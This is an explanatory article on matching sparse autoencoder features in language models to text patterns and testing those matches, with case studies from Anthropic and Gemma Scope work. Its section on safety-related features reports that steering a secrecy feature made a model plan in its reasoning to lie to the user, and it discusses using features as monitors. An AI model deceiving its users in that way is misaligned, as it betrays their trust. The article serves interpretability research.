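# Matching sparse autoencoder features to input patterns in language models, and checking the match

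## How a feature is matched to a pattern and scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret, called features. One SAE can have anything from a few hundred to tens of millions of features. Researchers don't choose these features in advance, so they have no labels after training. One way to interpret them is to start from a property of text, such as Arabic script, words beginning with S, an angry tone or step-by-step reasoning, and search for features that become active where the property occurs.

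A successful search yields a feature with a label. Researchers use such labels to argue that a model represents a concept, to watch for the concept while the model runs, or to change the model's behaviour. These uses depend on the label being right, but a feature can score very well on a pattern while responding to something else that often appears alongside it.

### Tokens, activations and neurons

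A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and other short pieces of text produced by a program called a tokenizer. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often a few thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation vector. It carries what the model has computed up to that layer about the token and the text before it. Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The running total from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading from this stream and writing to it.

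Information moves only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen compare the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the token "bar", the model cannot distinguish the two meanings because the words that distinguish them come later. A feature's activation at a token likewise cannot depend on later text, which matters when choosing which tokens to label as showing a pattern.

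Many of a language model's neurons, the individual units inside its layers, respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to match to a single pattern. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server), English dialogue and academic citations. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, so each neuron takes part in many of them. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time.

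Superposition may not fully explain why a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though the model has no superposition.

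Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a model's MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately) are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs. Calling neurons unreadable is therefore too strong, and the difficulty of reading them is a weaker reason to use SAEs than it was in 2023. SAEs are still a very common tool for matching features to input patterns, and anyone can download trained ones for many open models.

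### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let x be an activation vector with n numbers in it, and let the SAE have m features, where m is usually much larger than n. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number per feature:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W is a matrix and c a vector, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the features that are left:

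x̂ = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ

Each vᵢ is a learned vector with as many entries as x, and b is a learned constant. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that grows with every active feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large λ leaves few features active but loses information about x, while a small λ reconstructs x well but uses so many features that the result is hard to interpret. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations and sets the others to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero.

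The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on that token, and vᵢ is the feature's direction. Researchers normally scale vᵢ to length 1, so that the activation alone measures how much of that direction the SAE detects in x. The average number of features active on a token is called L0. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the active features together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remainder, x − x̂, is the SAE's error, which can contain information that no feature represents.

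Row i of the encoder matrix W determines when feature i becomes active, and the decoder vector vᵢ is what the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector and think vᵢ better shows what the feature represents, because a good detector may also pick up signals that only help it cancel noise.

The loss doesn't refer to human concepts. An SAE learns whatever directions let it reconstruct x with few active features, and some of these match concepts people have words for. The pressure towards sparsity can even leave a feature inactive on tokens that its apparent meaning covers, an effect called feature absorption. The loss also doesn't measure how features affect the model's later output, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, these downstream effects can serve as a partly independent check on an interpretation.

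### From a pattern to a list of candidates

The search begins with a pattern and two sets of texts, one that shows the pattern and one that does not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for reasoning, using texts with and without it. Other researchers generate the texts. For *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts. Half were replies that a language model had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary replies to unrelated instructions. For the evaluation they added harder negatives, which use a word connected with the concept in a different sense. Without these, a feature for the word would look the same as a feature for the concept.

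Labels can also come from a source independent of the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums, with the users' own tags as labels. These tags are noisy. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having a Europe tag, and a Europe feature that fires on it will be counted as a false positive.

Next the researcher runs every text through the model and the SAE and records all m activations at every token. If the labels belong to whole texts, these have to shrink to one number per feature and text, a step called pooling. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over tokens t:

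aᵢ(text) = max over t of fᵢ(xₜ)

They chose the maximum activation over tokens because it keeps the most salient activation and reduces the influence of text length and of repeated cues. A feature still has more chances to fire in a long text. A more serious problem is that the score depends on a single token, so a feature that fires on one characteristic word per text can look as if it tracks the whole passage. The mean over tokens spreads the weight more evenly but dilutes a pattern that occupies three words of a long document. Jørgensen and Hansen use the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all, and count the text as a hit when that share passes a threshold.

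Once each feature has one number per text, the computer can score every feature by how well it separates the two sets of texts and keep the highest-scoring ones. Researchers call this contrastive selection. How many features to keep is a matter of judgement. Wu and colleagues keep one per concept, Ma and colleagues keep 100, and *MAxBench* (2026), a later benchmark of concept recovery, treats the number as a setting to tune because a single feature may not correspond cleanly to a concept.

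Last, the researcher reads the texts on which each candidate feature is most active, with the active tokens highlighted, and checks whether the pattern is there. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate each feature most, and they call examples that activate a feature to varying extents one of their primary tools. Weaker examples are useful because they often look quite different from strong ones. Some groups have a second language model do the reading. Either way, the list includes only places where the feature fired, so it can't reveal places where the feature should have fired but didn't.

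### The selection scores

The simplest score is the mean difference, the average pooled activation on texts with the pattern minus the average on texts without it. It favours features with large activations in general. A feature that ranges from 0 to 80 can top the list on a loose association, while a perfectly selective one that never exceeds 2 sits far below. Cohen's d corrects for this by measuring the difference in units of spread:

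d = (mean with pattern − mean without) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2), with n₁ and n₂ the numbers of texts in the two sets and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. By convention 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A d of 0.8 still leaves the two groups overlapping heavily.

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn text with the pattern (a positive) gets a higher activation than a randomly drawn text without it (a negative), with ties counting as half. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) equivalently defines it as the area under the curve that plots the share of positives above an activation threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold varies. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUC depends only on how the activations rank,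 so a feature's scale doesn't affect it. AUC penalizes features that are reliable but narrow. A feature that fires on 40% of the positives and none of the negatives has an AUC of only 0.70, because the other 60% of positives tie with the negatives.

Selecting features by AUC can improve detection considerably. The concepts in *AxBench* came from automatically written labels of SAE features, so each concept already had a feature of its own. Those features detected their concepts with a mean AUC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature with the highest AUC on the training examples for each concept, the mean AUC on the evaluation set rose to 0.917.

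Two other scores use a probe, a simple classifier trained with labels directly on the model's activations. A linear probe learns a vector w and a constant, and classifies an activation x by whether w·x plus the constant is above zero. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use a version restricted to k features in *A is for Absorption*. They first train a probe on all the SAE's features with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then take the k features with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those alone. With k = 1, this selects a single feature. If the probe scores much higher with two features than with one, the SAE has probably divided the pattern between them, which is called feature splitting.

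The alternative is to train a probe on x itself and look for the feature whose direction lies closest to w, by cosine similarity:

cos(vᵢ, w) = (vᵢ·w) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Chanin and colleagues applied it to the encoder's directions and found that one feature, or at most a couple, stood out clearly for each of their patterns. Different scores do not always agree. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked features for positive and negative sentiment by four statistical criteria, including mean difference, difference in firing frequency and mutual information. The features closest to the probe's direction were mostly at the top, but several ranked far down. Liu and colleagues attribute this to splitting, in which several features have similar directions but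 only some respond strongly enough to rank high.

All of these scores tend to overstate how well the chosen feature matches the pattern, because in a dictionary of many thousands of features, a few will separate two small sets of texts by chance. This is the multiple testing problem. Computing the final score on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that were not used to choose the feature, avoids this bias. Leaks from the held-out data into the selection process are easy to overlook. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used test-set results when choosing k, which the paper itself describes as a slight leakage.

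### Precision, recall and the base rate

To call a feature a detector, one has to count its mistakes. Choose a threshold above which the feature counts as firing (often simply zero), and let TP be the number of pattern tokens on which it fires, FP the number of other tokens on which it fires, and FN the number of pattern tokens it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

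F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern on which the feature fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low whenever either is low. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the explanation as the prediction and the neuron's firing as the truth, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

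Jørgensen and Hansen note that a feature with high precision and low recall, or the reverse, probably stands for a sub-category, a super-category or a neighbour of the label. If the pattern is sport, a baseball feature would have high precision and low recall, while a feature for competitions of every kind, including elections, would have low precision and high recall.

Precision also depends on how common the pattern is in the test set, which has nothing to do with the feature. In an invented example, a feature fires on 90% of Italian words and on 1% of all other tokens. The table gives its results on 100,000 tokens with three shares of Italian.

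| Share of Italian tokens | Correct firings | False firings | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

Every row describes the same feature. On a balanced test set, almost all of its firings are correct, but where Italian makes up one token in a hundred, more than half are wrong. Recall stays at 90% in every row, and AUC stays at about 0.95 if the feature is treated as simply on or off. A high AUC is therefore a poor guide to how the feature will perform in ordinary text, where most patterns that people search for are rare. For this reason, Wu and colleagues report F1 twice, once with half the examples positive and once after adding 3,600 negatives, which brings the positives down to about 1%.

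F1 scores for a common pattern and a rare one are not comparable for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen get around this with a calibrated F1, which multiplies the false positives by

((1 − π₀)π) / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the pattern's actual share of the test set and π₀ is a reference share that the researcher picks. The result is the F1 that the feature would have if the pattern occurred at rate π₀. Applied to the balanced row above with π₀ = 1%, the factor is 99, the 500 false firings count as 49,500, and F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.62, as in the row below it. Jørgensen and Hansen settled on a π₀ of one in a thousand, which is severe on false alarms. With few positive examples the calibrated score is still erratic, and they discard any tag with fewer than 50.

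### Ablation and steering

All the scores so far come from watching. To find out what a feature does, researchers change its activation and let the model carry on from there. The general form replaces fᵢ(x) with a chosen value α:

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ(x))vᵢ

The rest of x, including the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, stays as it was. Setting α to zero is ablation, and it subtracts the feature's contribution:

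x′ = x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ

The effect of the ablation is the change in a measure m of the output, m(x′) − m(x). For a task with one correct answer, Chanin and colleagues define m as the model's raw score for the correct next token minus its average raw score for the wrong ones. A clearly negative effect means the model did worse without the feature. An effect near zero is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information.

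Steering pushes the other way. One either fixes α at a high value on every token or simply adds a multiple of the direction,

x′ = x + λvᵢ

where λ now stands for the strength of the push, and then reads what the model writes. Liu and colleagues steer with many features at once, adding up the directions that go with the wanted behaviour, each weighted by its mean activation, and subtracting those that go with its opposite. The strength needs care. Wu and colleagues found that with every method they tried, a stronger push made the model follow its instructions less well. Jørgensen and Hansen, who are on the whole favourable to SAEs, call the technique "controlled damage".

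### Three claims a match can support

The weakest claim is that the feature correlates with the pattern, meaning that its activations are higher on average in texts that have the pattern. Contrastive selection establishes only this, and only for the texts it compares. A stronger claim is that the feature detects the pattern, firing wherever it occurs and not firing elsewhere, even in texts that contain what usually accompanies the pattern but not the pattern itself. Supporting this claim requires measuring precision and recall on held-out data, with a realistic base rate and deliberately difficult negatives. Only an intervention can support the strongest claim, that the model uses the feature, so that changing the feature changes what the model does with the pattern.

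Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. To test for use, they take a prompt such as "The year after Y is", replace a neuron's value with the value it takes for a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. Templeton and colleagues aim to show that a feature's concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. They also caution against reading much into the existence of, say, a deception feature, because a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

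Researchers disagree about how well detection predicts a feature's usefulness for steering. In *AxBench*, selecting features by AUC greatly improved detection, as described above, but did not improve steering: on a scale from 0 to 2, the mean steering score was 0.157 with the selected features and 0.165 with the originals. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) offers a reason. It takes the tokens that a feature's direction promotes most in the model's output and gives the feature two scores. The input score measures how well the feature's activations line up with those tokens in the input, and the output score measures how well the tokens match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Liu and colleagues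 add that rank is a loose guide among the top features. They kept the best 50 features, drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150, and repeated this 32 times; some of the mixtures steered better than the top 100.

Jørgensen and Hansen found the opposite tendency. Features they matched to Stack Exchange tags steered about as well on *AxBench* as LoRA, a light form of retraining, and removing the filter based on output scores reduced performance only slightly. Their tags are broad topics with plenty of examples, and they tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, which may explain much of the difference. A feature that detects such a topic well is therefore a promising candidate for steering, but for other patterns this needs to be tested. Even successful steering shows only that intervening on a direction can change the output. Ablation on ordinary text comes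 closer to testing whether the model normally relies on the feature.

Choosing the pattern first makes it easy to slide from the weakest claim to the strongest. Some feature always ranks first, even if the SAE has learned nothing like the pattern, and that feature is labeled with the pattern's name before anyone reads its strongest examples. Readers therefore know what they are supposed to find. The texts can also mislead. If most of the Italian examples came from cookbooks, a feature for food would score well. Similarly, texts that reason step by step are full of "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for those words could pass for one that tracks reasoning. Jørgensen and Hansen recall an earlier finding that the apparent meaning of neurons in the language model BERT changed with the dataset researchers used to look for it. Ma and colleagues recommend treating a contrastive match as a hypothesis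 and testing it on texts that have the cue words without the pattern, and on texts that have the pattern without the cue words.

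## Early tests on Arabic script, DNA and the Golden Gate Bridge

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study whose tests became a template for later work. They trained a one-layer language model with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained SAEs on 8 billion of the neurons' activation vectors. Most of their detailed results come from an SAE with 4,096 features. Others had trained SAEs on language models earlier or at the same time, but this study tested individual features unusually thoroughly.

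A one-layer model writes badly, but its features act on the output almost directly. Researchers can therefore compare the text that activates a feature with the tokens that the feature makes more likely.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examines four features that seemed to respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Each was the feature most active on its pattern. For each one, the paper tries to show that it fires almost only on the pattern, fires on most of the pattern, affects the output as expected, isn't simply a neuron, and resembles a feature in another model. The paper acknowledges that these four were cherry-picked because they are easy to analyse.

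### A computed stand-in for hand labels

Testing whether a feature fires on a pattern takes labels for millions of tokens, far more than people could read. Bricken and colleagues computed a score instead, which they call a proxy:

score(s) = log( P(s | pattern) / P(s) )

Here s is a short string of text that ends at the token in question. P(s) is the probability of the string in the whole dataset, estimated by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and P(s | pattern) is its probability in text that shows the pattern. A positive score means the string is more typical of the pattern than of text in general. The score is a log ratio because features add to the model's raw scores for the next token, which are also logarithmic.

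For DNA, they treated a sequence as letters drawn at random from A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼. The token "CAT" then has a probability of 1/64, far higher than its frequency in ordinary text, so it would score as DNA even in a sentence about a cat. They therefore scored only groups of two or more tokens.

For Arabic script they used Bayes' rule, which gives P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) P(s) / P(Arabic). Substituting this into the score cancels P(s):

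score(s) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

The Unicode standard gives Arabic characters their own blocks of numbers, so a program can recognise them from their numbers alone. P(Arabic | s) is 1 if every character in the string s is in those blocks and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. P(Arabic) is 0.13%, the share of training tokens in Arabic script. A fully Arabic string therefore scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16.4, which makes the score practically a yes-or-no rule.

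Character fragments are the exception. The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and for such a token P(Arabic | s) is the share of its occurrences that belong to Arabic script. With a cutoff of zero, a fragment counts as Arabic if that share is above 0.13%, which is a generous threshold.

### The Arabic-script feature

Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This is the feature's precision when Arabic script appears at its natural frequency, 0.13% of tokens. Together, the two figures imply that the feature fires on at most about 3 in 10,000 tokens of other text.

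Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic where the feature was barely active, compared with 98% where its activation was above 5. Some of the apparent errors may come from the proxy, which counts punctuation and other shared characters as non-Arabic. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that the feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would mostly affect weak activations. They argue that weak activations matter less, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output is almost proportional to its activation. When they weighted each token by activation, most of the total came from Arabic text.

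In a random sample of texts, the Arabic-script feature missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Where the tokenizer had split a character, the feature usually fired only on the last piece, while a different feature fired on the first. Because of this feature splitting, no single feature covers all Arabic text.

The study reports a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the feature and the proxy, thresholded at zero, over 40 million tokens, but gives no separate figure for recall. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match. For a rare pattern and a feature that is simply on or off, it roughly equals the square root of precision times recall, so a precision of 81% would imply a recall of about 68%. Real activations vary in strength, so this estimate is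 rough, but the feature probably misses a good deal of Arabic text.

To test the feature's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its direction by the model's output weights, which shows how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The effect on most tokens was near zero. The tokens it raised most formed a small, separate group of Arabic characters and pieces of them.

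Such weights can exaggerate a feature's importance, for instance if it fires only where the rest of the model has already ruled out the tokens it promotes. So the researchers ablated the feature on real text, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share. The researchers also had the model continue the numbers from 1 to 10 while they held the feature at its maximum. When they held features high in this way, the generated text matched the features' labels.

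The feature did not correspond to any single neuron, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed it. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

They then trained a second model from different random starting weights and trained an SAE on it. One feature in the second SAE had activations that correlated at 0.91 with the original feature's. The two features' effects on individual output tokens correlated at only 0.23. Both features raised Arabic tokens, but they also had small, apparently random effects on thousands of others.

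An SAE might also pick up regularities in the text that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the trained model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the SAE's features fired on single tokens, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest.

### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The other three features went through similar tests, with more varied results:

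| Pattern | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A low correlation with the proxy can have several causes. For Hebrew, part of the gap is probably another case of splitting, because a companion feature fires on the token that begins most Hebrew characters. For DNA, Bricken and colleagues read examples where the feature and the proxy disagreed. In all but two, the feature had correctly fired on a DNA sequence that the proxy's strict rule excluded, such as one with spaces between groups of letters. The DNA feature sometimes doesn't fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, which is reasonable when a few capital letters might not be DNA.

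Towards Monosemanticity attributes the mismatch between the base64 feature and the base64 rule mostly to the rule, which also accepts hexadecimal strings. These use only the digits and the letters A to F, and the SAE has a separate feature for them. This explanation may well be right, but a low correlation could come from either a bad feature or a bad rule, and the people who read the cases where the two disagreed already had an interpretation of the feature in mind.

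A smaller SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, while the SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They hadn't thought to look for such a feature, and a search for features that detect base64 in general would have scored this one as a poor detector.

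The parallel work *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature with a similar gap. It fires almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them.

Most features can't be checked against a simple rule. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a feature for text about fantasy games. To test a broader sample, one of them scored 162 features and neurons out of 14 without knowing which were which, using examples from across the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, though weaker activations again fitted the interpretations less well.

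### Grading the Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues went beyond this toy model and trained SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They examined four features that seemed to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. No list of characters can pick out texts on these subjects, so they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the texts.

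For each feature they drew about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data. Opus compared the feature's proposed description with the text, in which the activating part was highlighted, and gave a grade from 0 to 3. In Templeton and colleagues' rubric, the grades mean:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to something away from the highlighted part.
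- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted part, or related to the text near it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted part.

They checked a number of the grades by hand and plotted them against the strength of the activation.

Strong activations matched the features' descriptions very well. Nearly all of the bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

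Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. The model may use activation strength to represent confidence, or a feature may respond more strongly to central examples of a concept than to related ones. The SAE may have separated neighbouring features badly, overlapping directions may interfere, or the description of the feature may be slightly wrong. The researchers don't consider very weak activations especially meaningful, and note that rounding small activations to zero can improve precision with little harm to the reconstruction.

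The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a good objection to the bridge feature's name. By the study's own grades, the feature's median activation is on text unrelated to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the graph that fewer than 10% of activations are strong enough to fit the name.

This matters little for steering, which sets the feature to a high value anyway. But shutting a system down whenever a code-error feature fires would cause constant false alarms, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

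A commenter on the post replied that activations should count in proportion to their size, and Templeton and colleagues likewise say that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. That is plausible when comparing activations of a single feature, but activation strength is a poor guide to which features matter most. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Only three of the ten most active features on that prompt were among the ten whose ablation most affected the answer. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five with the largest effect but ranked only 70th by activation.

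The grades also measure almost nothing about recall, because the feature fired on every graded text. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They found it hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way, and a feature may represent something narrower than its description.

As a basic check, Anthropic's researchers ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. This is impressive because the model has to recognise the bridge across scripts, but the test used only a handful of sentences, all of which name the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the feature fires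 on it. That would be easy to do and much more informative, although it would still miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it.

Steering gave clearer evidence of an effect. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had interpreted the feature using only the texts that activate it, so this result confirmed a prediction of their interpretation, though at an activation far outside the feature's normal range.

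The best test of an abstract feature in "Scaling Monosemanticity" used hand-made examples. One feature fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, the researchers tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. To check whether it was a feature for typos, they tried the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it didn't fire. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which contain no typo. When they set the feature to a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code, and when they set it to a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug. They call it a code-error feature, but say they haven't shown that it covers all errors, and they suspect that other features also represent code errors.

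### Safety-related features and their names

The study attracted most attention for features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and unsafe code. Templeton and colleagues found them largely by searching for those subjects. They often wrote a prompt on a subject and looked at the most active features, with the help of automatically written labels. Many of those features responded to punctuation or particular words, so the researchers also used sets of prompts and kept the features that were active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, for example about AIs pretending to be good. The researchers found the unsafe-code feature by training a linear classifier on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, and they chose other features by their estimated effect on the model's answers.

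The evidence for these features is mostly a few of the examples that activate them most strongly, plus the results of steering. In one steering test, a secrecy feature was set to five times its maximum activation, and the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

The feature names deserve more caution. The study presents one feature under the heading "Treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Its examples concern company takeovers, online platforms that bring in advertising and prosecutors who break their word. A longer list in the appendix describes the same feature as people revealing their true goals after a triggering event, which fits the examples better. Another feature is called "Developing biological weapons" in one place, but the appendix describes it as discussion of the threat of biological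 weapons, which suggests something very different about what a model might do.

Templeton and colleagues say that their work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They also warn that steering a model into hateful language doesn't mean that it would write such things in normal operation. They found that asking the model about itself activates features for dangerous AI, consciousness and emotions, but they caution that this doesn't imply malicious goals or self-awareness. For example, the model may use a feature for emotions when it explains that it has none. They think the more interesting question is when these features activate, which their study leaves largely open.

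### What abstract patterns lose

Arabic script is nearly the easiest pattern to test. It has a clear beginning and end, and a program can label every token in millions of texts without reference to the feature. Researchers can then count false firings and misses at the pattern's natural frequency. Even so, the base64 result shows that an exact rule can be the wrong one.

For patterns such as deception or a tourist attraction, a person or a model has to judge whether each text fits, and reasonable judges will disagree about borderline cases. Judging is slow, so researchers tend to judge only texts that activate the feature. It is also harder to rule out that the feature responds to something that merely accompanies the pattern.

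An SAE may have no feature for a concept the model knows. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They estimate that an SAE would need around a billion working features to have one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

More recently, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined automatically written labels across languages, scripts and rewordings, and confirmed that a label that fits a feature's strongest examples may not fit elsewhere. In a check of features that had missed a script, a human annotator judged that 92% of the labels described the strongest examples at least partly, yet those labels did not reliably predict what the features did on other inputs. To measure recall directly, Chanin and colleagues used a pattern with an exact rule, the first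 letter of a word, and counted the words that each feature missed.

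## First-letter features and the words they miss

Chanin and colleagues found features that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but missed some of those words for no apparent reason. They also showed that ordinary SAE training rewards these gaps.

### The spelling task

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues used all the residual-stream SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, which cover every layer and a wide range of L0.

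The model receives a word like "dog" as a single token rather than as three letters, so it can only give the first letter if it has learned the spelling. Each prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Every word is a single token made up only of English letters, with an optional leading space. Gemma-2-2B reliably gives the first letter of words of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole words as they get longer.

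Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation vector at the word itself, before the model had to answer. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and ran every evaluation on the other 20%. For each letter, they picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Picking the feature with the largest weight in a sparse probe instead gave nearly identical results, so the findings don't depend much on how they chose the features.

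The probes also help to interpret a miss. If the probe classifies a word correctly, the word's activation vector contains the letter in a readable form, so a feature that stays off on that word has missed information that was present.

### Precision and recall as L0 varies

None of the SAEs had features that performed as well as the probes. The probes had the advantage of being trained on labels, and they often beat SAE features on other labelled datasets too.

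The features' errors depended strongly on L0. Features in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. The average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

These averages hide differences between letters. For rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0, while for others it peaked at an L0 of around 30 to 50. No single setting was best for all 26 letters, even though the patterns are so similar, so a researcher who wants a detector for a particular pattern should probably try several SAEs.

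Lowering a precise feature's threshold doesn't fix low recall if the feature's activation on the missed words is exactly zero, because then no threshold separates them from words that begin with other letters.

A low L0 can also distort what the features represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 on artificial data in which 11 true features were active on average. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. At 18, some features were mixtures but many were still correct, while at 5 every feature was affected. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so this result is a reason to err on the high side.

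### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues examined one miss in detail. In a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S, and its F1 is 0.81. It fires on most S words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

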